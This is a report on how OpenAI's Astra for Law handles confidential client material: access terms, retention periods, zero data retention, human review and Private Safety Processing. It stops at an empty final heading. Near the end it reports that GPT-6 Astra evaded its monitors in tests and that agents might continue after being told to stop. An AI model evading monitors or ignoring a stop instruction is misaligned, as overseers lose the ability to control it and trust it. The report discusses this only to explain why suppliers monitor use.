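# Confidentiality controls in OpenAI's Astra for Law

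## What OpenAI announced for confidential client work

Astra for Law is a version of GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's large language models, set up for legal research and drafting. OpenAI announced it on September 17, 2026, for law firms and the companies that sell them software. A law firm that uses an AI model usually sends some of its clients' confidential information to the company running the model, so OpenAI announced confidentiality measures along with the product. They appear in OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) under the heading "Legal-grade trust and controls".

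Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*, explains that OpenAI made Astra for Law by adding a legal search index and instructions for legal analysis to its existing GPT-6 Astra model. The index covers US case law, statutes, regulations, court rules and administrative decisions across more than 230 million web addresses. The case law comes from CourtListener, a database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. On 200 questions from a legal research test by the evaluation company Vals AI, Astra for Law passed the overall correctness check 54% of the time, compared with 38.7% for GPT-6 Astra with ordinary web search.

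The index holds public law, which is not confidential. Confidential material enters when a lawyer types a client's facts into a question, uploads a draft contract or connects ChatGPT to the firm's document store. The confidentiality controls concern that material and the answers the model produces from it.

### Who could use it, and when

At launch, OpenAI gave only "selected" law firms access to Astra for Law, according to Reuters' *OpenAI launches legal-focused AI platform, escalating race for law firm users* (2026). Those firms used it in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where it appeared in the model menu as GPT-6 Astra Law. A version for the API, which lets other companies' software send requests to OpenAI's models, was due later. Riley found no date or price for it.

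The delay matters to firms that buy their AI through a legal software company. OpenAI names two API customers, Harvey and Legora, which make AI tools for lawyers, and writes that they "will be able to build on" Astra for Law. A lawyer working in Harvey on launch day was not yet using Astra for Law through it, and could not assume that the new terms covered the work.

Reuters lists the large firms Sullivan & Cromwell, Ropes & Gray, Cooley, Latham & Watkins and Wachtell Lipton as having worked with OpenAI to test and develop legal applications. *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, with early access for select firms* (Lewallen, 2026) names three of them. The firms that helped with development may not all have access to the finished product, though the two groups probably overlap a good deal.

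Two months later, on November 17, 2026, OpenAI released an updated Astra for Law. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) invited every ChatGPT Enterprise customer to request access. ChatGPT Enterprise is OpenAI's chat product for organisations, with administrator controls and its own contract terms. The invitation extends well beyond law firms, since a bank or manufacturer with a ChatGPT Enterprise contract can now request access for its legal department. The wording does not promise that OpenAI will grant these requests, and a solo lawyer with a personal ChatGPT subscription would apparently need a different contract before asking.

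OpenAI led its November post with test results, including first place in an evaluation covering 24 areas of law. Those results concern the quality of the legal work and provide no evidence about what happens to a client's file, so they aren't relevant to a firm's confidentiality review.

### How Trusted Access decides

OpenAI controls access to Astra for Law through a programme called Trusted Access. It covers lawyers and people working under their supervision, which would ordinarily include paralegals and trainees. Reuters describes a special programme that includes protections for confidential client work, so admission seems to bring contract terms as well as access to the model. Those terms may not apply to a firm's existing use of plain GPT-6 Astra under a ChatGPT Enterprise contract.

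OpenAI does not appear to have published eligibility conditions for the law programme. Reuters puts the word "selected" in quotation marks but gives no selection criteria, and Riley refers to "eligible firms" without defining the term. An applicant would at least want to know whether firm size or contract value matters, whether firms outside the United States qualify, and whether "supervision" covers contract reviewers employed by an outside agency.

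OpenAI runs programmes under the same name in other fields, and some of their rules are public. *Trusted Access for Cyber* is for defensive security work. Applicants may have to describe their organisation and its security capabilities, the work they want to support and the OpenAI workspace they expect to use. OpenAI reviews each request. Applicants to *Trusted Access for Life Sciences* supply additional information about their organisation and their proposed uses, so that OpenAI can tell credible research groups from people with no legitimate scientific need.

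It would be risky to assume that those conditions will apply to law. OpenAI vets applicants to the cyber and life sciences programmes because the models could help someone carry out an attack or cause biological harm. A law firm's main worry is protecting its own material, including from the supplier. Security teams must also keep their approved workspace for internal work and may not use it to power products for customers or give third parties access, whereas OpenAI plans for Harvey and Legora to build Astra for Law into products that they sell. At most, one can reasonably guess that OpenAI will consider who is asking for access and what they want it for.

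### The controls, and which of them existed

Riley reports two controls and one design project. Of the two controls, only the exclusion from human review applied to Astra for Law at launch. The table also includes a measure that OpenAI announced for GPT-6 Astra in general, because firms may otherwise mistake it for part of Astra for Law.

| Control | What it does | Position at the September launch |
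|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from human review | Keeps people working for OpenAI from reading a firm's ChatGPT Enterprise content, by default | Available |
| Zero data retention (ZDR) | OpenAI does not keep prompts or answers on the API after processing, with stated exceptions | Conditional: for eligible firms, on an API version with no release date |
| Information permissions | Decide which people may reach which documents | In design with Latham & Watkins |
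| Ethical walls | Keep named people in a firm away from one client's matter | In design with Latham & Watkins |
| Client instructions | Carry a client's own restrictions into the system | In design with Latham & Watkins |
| Administrator controls on deployment | Let an organisation decide how broadly to deploy GPT-6 Astra | Announced for enterprises generally, not only for law firms |

ZDR and the human-review exclusion apply to different products. Under ZDR, OpenAI keeps nothing once it has processed a request, but ZDR applies to the API, and the first firms to receive Astra for Law received it in ChatGPT and Codex. ZDR therefore did not cover their use of it in ChatGPT. A partner who told a client in September that "OpenAI does not retain anything" would have been describing the API, where Astra for Law was not yet available.

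The human-review exclusion did fit the product that firms had at the time. It reportedly applies "by default", so a firm needs to know who can change that default and when OpenAI makes exceptions. Riley also mentions eligible firms and the exclusion in a single sentence, which leaves unclear whether the exclusion depends on eligibility or comes with every ChatGPT Enterprise contract. It is worth getting the answer in writing, because it determines whether a firm gains anything on human review by applying to Trusted Access.

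Some of the protections are older than Astra for Law. Since 2023 OpenAI has not, by default, trained its models on what business customers put into ChatGPT Enterprise or the API, and approved API customers in any industry have been able to arrange zero data retention (ZDR). A firm comparing offers should look at what the legal version adds to those terms.

At the general launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also reported results from an internal benchmark of difficult business tasks, in which a model operating a computer might expose confidential information, share a dashboard too broadly or delete data. It said GPT-6 Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. This matters to a firm that lets the model act inside its systems, because a careless action can reveal confidential information just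 as a curious employee can. But the figures are relative, so they don't show how many mistakes a firm should expect in a thousand tasks. The scenarios also came from business in general, where nobody has to keep information about clients on opposite sides of a deal separate. And better behaviour by the model doesn't replace a permission system that blocks harmful actions altogether.

Latham's part of the announcement concerns that kind of system. In September the firm was working with OpenAI on governance design, and firms could not yet use the results. Until the system is finished, a firm using Astra for Law has to enforce its ethical walls and its clients' restrictions with its existing tools, or keep the affected matters out of Astra. Some clients forbid any use of AI on their work, so their matters have to stay out.

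### What the plugins add to the firm's side

The launch also increased the amount of client material ChatGPT could reach. Astra for Law launched with 26 plugins from legal software companies. A plugin lets ChatGPT read from, or act in, another system. Ambrogi (2026), in *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal*, noted that OpenAI's announcement named only Harvey, iManage, Legora and Thomson Reuters, and that OpenAI did not answer when he asked for the complete list. He compiled a partial list of twelve entries from the companies that wrote to him.

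The entries vary widely in how much confidential information they expose. CourtListener supplies public legal research material. The Everlaw plugin lets a legal team work with its case evidence from ChatGPT, and the Laurel plugin retrieves lawyers' time entries, which often briefly describe a client's concerns. DeepJudge searches a firm's internal documents. Intapp Celeste lets users search, create and update records, so a mistake there could alter the firm's files as well as reveal them.

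Each connection brings in another supplier with its own contract, storage and staff. OpenAI's promises about what it keeps or reads do not bind that supplier, so the firm has to check the supplier's terms separately. It also has to decide which plugins to allow and who may use them. Joel Hron, chief technology officer at Thomson Reuters, told Riley that "the value is not in connectivity alone" and that legal professionals also need governance. Thomson Reuters sells legal software and has an interest in saying so, but his point also applies to its own products.

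Custom tools raise a similar issue inside the firm. OpenAI engineers working at Sullivan & Cromwell helped build an agreement analyser on ChatGPT Enterprise. It reviews new deals using the firm's negotiating playbooks and selected precedents, then proposes changes to the text. A law firm's precedents usually come from work for earlier clients, so someone has to choose which ones the tool may use and remove anything an earlier client would not want a later one to see. The word "selected" suggests that Sullivan & Cromwell makes this choice, and no OpenAI setting could make it for the firm.

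*Do Androids Dream of Billable Hours?* (Davy, 2026) introduces an article by the lawyer Brenda Leong that treats AI as an internal governance problem for law firms as well as a subject on which they advise clients. Leong asks for technical literacy, strong controls, careful dealings with vendors and human accountability for all AI-assisted legal work, but vendors can sell only some of these.

### What "legal-grade" means

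"Legal-grade" appears to be OpenAI's own description. No bar regulator or standards body is known to certify software under that name, so customers have no certificate or audit report to request, and two suppliers could use the phrase for quite different terms. By contrast, customers can ask a supplier for its certificate under ISO 27001, a published standard for managing information security, or for a SOC 2 report, which contains an independent auditor's findings on the company's controls.

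A firm therefore has to judge each control separately, by comparing the contract with the duties lawyers owe. Needing to do this does not mean the controls are weak. The comparison requires an understanding of four legal terms.

### The legal terms

The duty of confidentiality is a rule of professional conduct. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which US states have adopted in varying forms, a lawyer must keep secret all information connected with a client's matter. The lawyer may disclose it only with the client's informed consent, with implied authority to do so as part of the work, or under a listed exception. The duty covers information from any source, including facts the client never mentioned, and requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access.

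Attorney-client privilege is a rule of evidence that lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer made to obtain or give legal advice, and stop the lawyer from disclosing them. It covers the communications but not the underlying facts, which remain open to discovery by other means. The client can lose the privilege by sharing the communications with outsiders.

Work-product protection covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation, such as interview notes or a draft trial plan. The other side can sometimes obtain this material by showing that it substantially needs it and cannot reasonably get the equivalent elsewhere. Courts protect a lawyer's own opinions and strategy more strongly.

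Informed consent is a client's agreement to a course of action after the lawyer has adequately explained its material risks and the reasonable alternatives. A signature without that explanation is not informed consent. If a firm seeks consent to use Astra for Law, its explanation has to match the product and settings it will use.

The duty of confidentiality is much wider than privilege, so a leak can breach the duty without ending the privilege. Suppose a firm is advising a manufacturer on a secret plan to buy a rival. A partner preparing a sales pitch for another company asks an AI tool to summarise the firm's recent deals. The summary includes the planned purchase, and the partner sends the pitch without checking it. The firm has breached its duty by revealing information about a client's matter without permission, even if the recipient deletes the pitch at once. But the pitch contained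 none of the firm's advice to the manufacturer, so the firm's memo on the legal risks is still privileged. If the rival later sues over the bid, its lawyers cannot use the leak to demand the memo. If the partner had attached the memo, they could have argued that the privilege was lost, and a court would probably have asked how careful the firm had been beforehand and how quickly it tried to get the document back.

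## How long OpenAI keeps client material

A hacker could steal any stored copy of a client's memo, and a court could demand it. How many copies OpenAI holds, and for how long, depends on the product the firm uses and on settings that the firm or its software supplier chooses.

### Four promises about data

OpenAI makes four promises to business customers that people often confuse. It does not train models on their data by default, deletes data after a set period, keeps no prompts or answers under zero data retention (ZDR), and encrypts what it stores.

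OpenAI promises not to train future models on client material unless the customer opts in. This protects confidentiality because a model can sometimes repeat passages of its training text to other users. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates lawyers in that state, describes an experiment in which researchers recovered personal information word for word from an early OpenAI model, even though the information appeared in only one training document. However, excluding a memo from training does not prevent a supplier from storing it for years.

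OpenAI usually keeps a copy of material for up to 30 days after a customer deletes it, with exceptions for security and legal obligations. The copy remains exposed until that period ends.

Zero data retention (ZDR) removes the retention period for the prompts and answers it covers. OpenAI's computers still have to receive and process a memo to produce an answer. OpenAI also collects account details, usage statistics and billing information, so its records could show that a firm used the service, but not what the memo said.

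OpenAI encrypts stored data with AES-256 and data in transit with TLS 1.2 or later, the technology behind secure websites. Someone who stole a disk from a data centre couldn't read the data on it without the key. Encryption doesn't shorten the time OpenAI keeps data, though, and OpenAI's systems have to decrypt a memo before the model can work on it.

Customers can also control the encryption keys through an option that OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* calls Enterprise Key Management. On the API, it applies to content that features store, and OpenAI supports key services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A firm should be able to make those stored copies unreadable by withdrawing its key, but it would still depend on how OpenAI handles the memo while a request is running.

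### A request under zero data retention

A customer has to apply for zero data retention (ZDR) through OpenAI's sales team. If OpenAI approves, the customer accepts additional requirements and takes responsibility for making sure its users follow OpenAI's usage rules. An administrator then turns ZDR on for the whole organisation or for individual projects, and can turn it off for a single project. A particular piece of software may therefore not use ZDR even if OpenAI has approved the customer for it.

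OpenAI does not appear to have published separate ZDR terms for Astra for Law. The best available indication is the guide to data controls that OpenAI publishes for all API developers. Under those rules, a request containing a memo goes through four steps:

1. The customer's software sends the memo and a question to OpenAI over an encrypted connection.
2. Automated systems check the request for misuse and scan any image or file for child sexual abuse material.
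3. The model reads the memo and writes an answer. OpenAI may keep some of the model's intermediate calculations, in encrypted form, on the machine that did the work. This is called prompt caching, and it saves the model from repeating work if another request begins with the same text. The cached data expire within 24 hours.
4. OpenAI returns the answer and leaves the content out of its abuse-monitoring logs. It also refuses to store the answer for later use, even if the software asks it to.

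Without ZDR, OpenAI would instead keep the content in its monitoring logs for up to 30 days. The Responses API, one of the main ways to send requests, would also store the answer for at least 30 days by default.

The cached calculations are derived from the memo, though they are not a readable copy of it, and they can remain stored after the answer is delivered. A firm should not tell a client that every trace of the memo disappears as soon as the answer arrives.

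Some API features cannot work without stored data. Turning on ZDR does not stop them from storing it:

| Feature | What OpenAI stores | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| File uploads for repeated use | The files | Until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer set |
| Vector stores, which are searchable indexes of documents | The indexed content | Until the customer deletes it, then 30 days |
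| Saved conversations | The messages | Until the customer deletes them |
| Batch jobs, which handle many requests together | Data for the job | Until the customer deletes it |
| Background mode, for slow requests | The answer | About 10 minutes |
| Tools that run code on OpenAI's machines | Working files | Until the temporary environment expires or the customer deletes it |

Vector stores probably matter most for legal work, because software that answers questions about thousands of deal documents usually needs an index of them. A developer can build that index on OpenAI's servers or elsewhere, and a supplier that says it "has ZDR" hasn't said which. Software can also pass material to an outside company's tool while answering, and that company's own terms govern its copy, as with plugins.

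OpenAI also offers Modified Abuse Monitoring, which is weaker than Zero Data Retention (ZDR) but easy to confuse with it. It keeps customer content out of the abuse monitoring logs, but features can still store answers under their normal rules. A software company with this arrangement could truthfully tell a law firm that OpenAI does not log the firm's prompts, even if OpenAI stored the answers for a month.

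The exception for child sexual abuse material applies whatever retention terms the customer has arranged. If the automated scan flags an image as possible abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that US law requires the company to report apparent child sexual abuse material. Most commercial firms will never encounter the exception. It matters to lawyers in criminal defence, child protection and some family cases, whose files may contain such images as evidence, or innocent photographs of children that a scan could flag by mistake. Firms that handle these cases need a rule about images before anyone uploads a case file.

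OpenAI can also make particular models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers, after giving them written notice, and it may then keep their content. A firm that received such a notice might have to correct what it had told its clients. If the firm uses a legal software company's product, the notice would presumably go to that company, as OpenAI's customer, so the firm's contract should require the company to pass it on.

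In August 2026 OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its most advanced models and previewed Private Safety Processing, an automated check for misuse across related requests. Customers who combine the check with ZDR must set up storage that they control, which adds a copy of the data outside OpenAI.

The Illinois ARDC calls ZDR the ideal setting for lawyers, but it defines the term differently from OpenAI. In its guide, ZDR means that the model never retains the lawyer's information and that the provider removes it from its servers immediately after the lawyer deletes it from the screen. A tool could store a chat for a year and still meet that definition, as long as the provider removed the chat immediately after the lawyer deleted it. Under OpenAI's definition, the company does not keep the prompt and answer in the first place. A firm that reads "zero data retention"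 in a contract should check which definition the supplier uses.

### Whether Astra for Law has reached the API

OpenAI announced ZDR for the API, so a firm needs the API version of Astra for Law, gpt-6-astra-law, to benefit from it. It is unclear whether OpenAI has released that version since the September launch. OpenAI's developer guide lists gpt-6-astra as eligible for regional storage, but not gpt-6-astra-law. This is weak evidence that the API version has not been released, since OpenAI could release a model on the API without offering regional storage for it. A firm can ask OpenAI or its software supplier whether gpt-6-astra-law is available on the API now and whether ZDR covers requests to it.

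GC AI, which sells AI software to company legal departments, writes that ChatGPT Business and ChatGPT Enterprise both offer zero data retention (ZDR) "on qualifying terms", but OpenAI's material describes ZDR as an option on the API platform. A firm can safely rely on ZDR for ChatGPT only if its contract with OpenAI grants it in writing.

### What ChatGPT Enterprise keeps

ChatGPT Enterprise stores chats so that users can return to them, and by default it keeps them until the user deletes them. According to OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* (2025, updated May 2026), the owner of a firm's workspace can set a workspace-wide retention period, but the minimum is 90 days. If a client requires deletion within 30 days, that setting isn't enough. The firm's lawyers would have to delete the chats themselves almost immediately, because OpenAI can take up to 30 days to complete a deletion.

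When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from the account immediately and nobody can restore it. OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* lists exceptions for security and legal obligations, and for chats that OpenAI has stripped of identifying details and disconnected from the account. The article covers several kinds of ChatGPT account, so a firm may want to ask whether the last exception applies to Enterprise. Archiving a chat does not change how long OpenAI keeps it. Temporary chats do not appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

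ChatGPT can save an uploaded document in an area called Library or Space, and deleting the chat does not delete the saved copy. In an Enterprise workspace, saved files follow the workspace's retention period. After a Library file expires, OpenAI may keep it in backups for up to 30 more days. A saved memo that nobody deletes can therefore exist for about 120 days under the shortest retention period. Some files that ChatGPT does not save to Library expire after 48 hours.

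Projects, which group related chats and documents, keep each file until someone deletes the file or the project, or until the workspace's retention period ends. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user has set up with particular instructions and reference documents. It keeps those documents until someone deletes the GPT. OpenAI's article does not mention the workspace retention period for custom GPTs, so a firm that loads old contracts into one should assume they will stay there until someone removes them.

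OpenAI's article gives no retention period for memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT carry details from one chat into later ones. A detail such as the name of a takeover target could be sensitive long after the original chat is deleted. Unless OpenAI confirms how deletion works for memory, the cautious choice is to keep the feature off for client work.

When a firm removes a lawyer from its workspace, the lawyer loses access immediately. OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace* says that what happens to the lawyer's chats depends on the plan, the feature and the workspace's retention policy. The firm's leaving procedure should therefore cover deleting client material as well as revoking access, though the firm's own record-keeping duties may require it to keep some material.

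None of these rules appears to be specific to Astra for Law. If a firm uses it in ChatGPT Enterprise, the ordinary Enterprise retention rules should apply unless the firm's Trusted Access terms change them.

### Storage region

Some clients require their data to stay in a particular country. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, moved to an OpenAI environment that stores data in Australia. OpenAI describes the move as part of a rollout in which the firm also reviewed contract protections and set rules about what information employees could enter.

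Choosing a region does not shorten how long OpenAI keeps data, and it may not determine where the model processes it. On the API, OpenAI offers storage in ten regions but processes requests locally only in the United States, Europe (the European Economic Area and Switzerland) and, for some models, the United Arab Emirates. If a London firm chose the United Kingdom, its content could be stored there but processed in another country. Processing location is especially important under zero data retention (ZDR), because the region setting has little stored content to apply to.

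To use a region outside the United States, a customer also needs approval for zero data retention (ZDR) or another special retention arrangement. OpenAI charges 10% more for regional service on recent eligible models. These rules apply to the API, so a firm using ChatGPT Enterprise should get the corresponding terms for its own workspace.

### One merger memo, sent three ways

For example, an associate at a law firm might want a two-page summary of the firm's memo to a manufacturer on the legal risks of buying a rival.

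If the associate uploads the memo to ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI stores the chat and the file, and ChatGPT may also save the file to Library. Deleting the chat when the deal closes would not delete the Library copy. The associate has to delete both, and OpenAI may then need another 30 days to remove them from its systems.

The firm could instead write its own software and send the memo through the API with ZDR. If the memo travels inside the request, OpenAI keeps only the encrypted cache, for up to 24 hours. But if the firm first uploads the memo to OpenAI's file service, perhaps to ask several questions about it, the file stays there until someone deletes it. The firm's software will probably also save the question and the summary, so the firm has to protect those copies and eventually delete them.

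A lawyer using a legal product built on the API deals with the software company, which in turn deals with OpenAI. The software company's ZDR approval covers its requests to OpenAI but not its own databases, where lawyers would expect to find their past work. In Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Legora describes its software using the ordinary GPT-6 Astra model to check figures across 41 documents in a single run. The software recorded each check for a lawyer to review. That record is another document about the client's finances, and Legora's systems probably hold it.

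| Where copies may remain | ChatGPT Enterprise | API with ZDR | Legal product using the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's systems | The original memo and any summary the associate saves | The original, plus whatever the firm's software saves | The original and any summary the associate downloads |
| OpenAI's chat history | The question and summary, until deletion or the end of the workspace period, then up to 30 days | None | None in ChatGPT |
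| OpenAI's file storage | The uploaded memo, possibly including a separate Library copy | None if the memo travels inside the request; otherwise until someone deletes it | Depends on how the software company built the product |
| OpenAI's API logs and cache | Does not apply | Encrypted cache for up to 24 hours | The same cache; without ZDR, also logs for up to 30 days and possibly stored answers |
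| The software company's systems | None, unless a plugin sends the memo there | None | Probably the memo and summary, and perhaps a search index, on the company's own terms |

A legal product may also send work to more than one AI supplier. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic had introduced a 30-day retention policy for business customers using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. If a product sent the memo to one of those models, ZDR at OpenAI would not stop Anthropic from keeping it. The firm needs to know every model supplier the product uses and whether the firm can block any of them for a given client.

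### When a court overrides deletion

OpenAI must keep data it has promised to delete if the law requires it. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and in May 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve output data it would otherwise have deleted, so that the Times could look for evidence. Users could still delete a chat from their account, but OpenAI had to keep a copy.

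According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as API use without zero data retention (ZDR). It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API use with ZDR. A lawyer who had pasted a client's facts into a personal Plus account could no longer rely on deleting the chat to erase them. The same was true of material in a legal product whose maker used the API without ZDR.

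The preservation order did not affect zero data retention (ZDR) customers because OpenAI had no stored prompts or answers of theirs to preserve. OpenAI did store ChatGPT Enterprise chats, but the court clarified at a hearing on May 27, 2025 that the order excluded them. A court in another case could decide differently about Enterprise data, so a firm has less assurance with Enterprise than with ZDR.

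OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that Judge Ona T. Wang filed the order on October 9. It followed an agreement between OpenAI and the news organisations. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) explains that OpenAI still had to preserve data it already held, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving output from certain accounts that the parties had agreed on. Later in October, OpenAI confirmed that it still stored some user data from April to September 2025, with access limited to a small legal and security team.

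The dispute then turned to whether the Times could see users' chats. OpenAI gives its side in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The Times asked for 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025 and later sought 20 million. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce the 20 million, and OpenAI appealed to the district judge in November 2025. The appeal failed, and OpenAI complied.

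Before giving the Times access, OpenAI used a process intended to remove or mask personal information in the conversations. It also imposed controls designed to stop the newspaper from copying or printing material not directly relevant. Masking names may help less with legal documents than with ordinary chats. Even with every name removed, a memo about a manufacturer's plan to buy its largest rival could reveal both companies to anyone who knows the industry.

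## Who at OpenAI can read client material

If OpenAI holds a copy of a client's memo, someone who works there may be able to open it. Human review means that an employee or contractor of the AI supplier reads what a customer typed or uploaded, or what the model answered. Software also examines every request, to answer it and to check it for misuse, but clients who ask who can see their files usually mean people.

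Suppliers have several reasons to let people read chats. If an automated check flags a chat as a possible attempt to write malware, an investigator may read it before deciding whether to suspend the account. If a firm reports that ChatGPT garbled a contract, a support engineer may need to open the chat to find the cause. A court order or a reporting law can require staff to look for particular material. Suppliers also have people read sample conversations and grade the answers to improve the model.

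A firm has more control over some of these reasons for access than others. It can refuse to show a chat to support and accept that a bug may go unfixed, but it can't refuse a court order made against OpenAI. Quality checks should worry business customers least, because OpenAI doesn't train on their data unless they opt in, though a supplier could still read chats to measure quality without training on them.

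### What the exclusion adds

Under the ordinary ChatGPT Enterprise terms, a few people at OpenAI can read a law firm's chats. ConductAtlas' *openai enterprise privacy*, a machine-written summary of those terms, describes a narrow group of authorised employees who may open conversations only for specific permitted reasons. OpenAI also has a round-the-clock security team that investigates suspicious activity, partly by hand, but it doesn't specify whether the investigators open customers' chats.

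For eligible firms using Astra for Law, OpenAI excludes ChatGPT Enterprise use from human review by default. *OpenAI запустила юридическую конфигурацию Astra for Law* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian news report, calls this an "eyes-off" mode and presents it as a guarantee that OpenAI's staff have no access to requests. That goes further than the wording Riley reports, because a default can have exceptions and a rule against reading chats doesn't make reading them impossible. Some engineers who run OpenAI's systems could presumably reach the text while the model is processing it.

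The exclusion most likely removes routine review. On ordinary terms, an automated flag could lead an employee to open the chat, but this should not happen for an eligible firm. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published contract wording that confirms this, so the middle column of the table is a judgement about what the exclusion probably does.

| Why someone might read a chat | Does the exclusion probably prevent it? | What the firm should settle in writing |
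|---|---|---|
| An automated check flags possible misuse | Yes, for ordinary flags | Whether OpenAI can lift the exclusion for a serious threat, and who decides |
| The firm asks for technical help | No, if the firm shares the chat itself | Who in the firm may share a chat, and whether rating an answer also sends it to OpenAI |
| A court order or reporting law applies | No | Whether OpenAI will warn the firm first, where the law allows it |
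| OpenAI wants to check the quality of answers | Yes | Whether anyone at the firm has opted in to sharing data |
| OpenAI is investigating a breach of its own systems | Unclear | Whether investigators may open the affected chats |

The law on reporting child sexual abuse images is one example. People review flagged images even under zero data retention (ZDR), so the exclusion is unlikely to prevent this review.

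### Contractors and the September 2026 class action

A firm should also check that the term "human review" in its contract covers review by contractors. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reported on September 14 that OpenAI pays contractors to read real chats. OpenAI announced Astra for Law three days later.

Two ChatGPT users have since filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about the privacy of their conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent. The plaintiffs still have to prove this, and a judge would have to decide whether they can sue on behalf of other users.

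Law360's summary calls the product ChatGPT without naming a plan. The plaintiffs are two individual users, which suggests personal accounts, but that is a guess. If they did use personal accounts, the case has little bearing on a firm's Enterprise workspace. It would matter a great deal to a firm whose lawyers sometimes use their own accounts for quick questions about clients, because the exclusion from human review doesn't cover those accounts.

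Constantin adds that the European Union's top court ruled in 2025 that the duty to tell users falls on the company that collects their data. A European law firm collects its clients' information before OpenAI receives it, so the firm itself may have to tell clients about OpenAI.

### Why suppliers want to inspect use

Suppliers worry about what customers could do with their strongest models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

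Checking requests one at a time can miss an attack. Someone might ask how a water company's remote login works, then which versions of the login software have known flaws, and then for help with a script that tries many addresses at once. A security consultant could have good reasons for any of these requests, but together, from a new account, they look more like preparation for a break-in. OpenAI also wants to detect people who repeatedly probe its safeguards or coordinate across several accounts.

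OpenAI also monitors all outside use of GPT-6 Astra in which the model operates tools. It does this because an AI agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, might act against instructions, for example by continuing after the user has told it to stop. This automated monitoring should cover a ChatGPT session that fetches a client's file through a plugin. OpenAI doesn't specify whether employees read the sessions that the monitor flags, so a firm should ask whether the exclusion covers those sessions.

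There is a reasonable argument for having people check some of this by hand. GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded its monitors in tests when OpenAI instructed it to, and an investigator might notice something the software missed. But the investigator would then be reading a client's file, and OpenAI accepts that letting a supplier keep sensitive content for safety monitoring conflicts with many organisations' obligations.

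Suppliers have dealt with this conflict differently. Axios reported that Anthropic chose 30-day retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Vaquill's *where your legal ai data actually goes*, a legal AI vendor's comparison of suppliers' terms, says Anthropic deletes data within 30 days unless the customer has agreed zero data retention (ZDR) with it, or it keeps data longer to enforce its usage policy or meet legal requirements. ZDR needs Anthropic's approval and is available only for eligible APIs and for its coding tool, Claude Code, on Enterprise plans. Even with ZDR, Anthropic keeps the results from its safety classifiers, programs that sort requests by the kind of risk they pose. Those results could show that something a lawyer sent set off a warning, though they are not the client's memo itself.

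Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service under separate terms. According to Vaquill, Microsoft doesn't make Azure customers' prompts and answers available to OpenAI, but its abuse monitoring can store a sample of them for human review by Microsoft, in the same geographic area as the customer's Azure service. Customers whom Microsoft approves for modified abuse monitoring avoid both the storage and the review. Riley mentions only OpenAI's own products as ways to access Astra for Law, so the Azure terms probably don't apply to it.

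A firm can't tell from a retention requirement whether anyone reads the stored material. A supplier could keep every request for 30 days and let only software examine it. But if the supplier also holds the encryption keys, a client relies on the supplier to follow its own rules about who may access the stored material.

### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI wants to detect patterns of misuse without relying only on such rules. It designed Private Safety Processing, which it previewed on August 19, 2026, so that its staff never see the content. OpenAI describes a process that works roughly as follows:

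1. The customer's software sends a request, and OpenAI's existing automated checks examine that request on its own.
2. The prompt and answer go into storage. For a customer with ZDR, the storage is on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store the content on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff would have no copy of the keys.
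3. Automated systems read related prompts and answers together and look for signs of misuse.
4. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives a signal giving the category of activity and its severity, without the prompts or answers. The customer receives the full alert.
5. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to take action. The customer can investigate using its own records, and can choose to send material to OpenAI if it wants to appeal or explain what it was doing.

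Private Safety Processing is supposed to leave OpenAI's staff with no means of reading a firm's chats. If it works as OpenAI describes, it would be a stronger protection than the ChatGPT Enterprise exclusion, under which the firm trusts the staff not to read them.

The preview leaves out several details that a firm would need. OpenAI doesn't explain where the software decrypts the stored text for checking, or who controls the software then. It also doesn't say how long customers must keep their content or define "related" requests. If one lawyer works for two clients on the same day, the system might examine both clients' material together, and the resulting alert might mention both.

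OpenAI planned to begin rolling out Private Safety Processing in September 2026 and to publish a technical white paper the same month. It is unclear whether it did either. In August, only early customers were testing the system. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported that the technical details were not yet public and that the system was for eligible enterprise and API customers, not personal ChatGPT plans. Riley doesn't list it among the controls for Astra for Law. A firm should treat it as still being tested until OpenAI confirms in writing that it is running for the firm's account.

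### A defence lawyer's file

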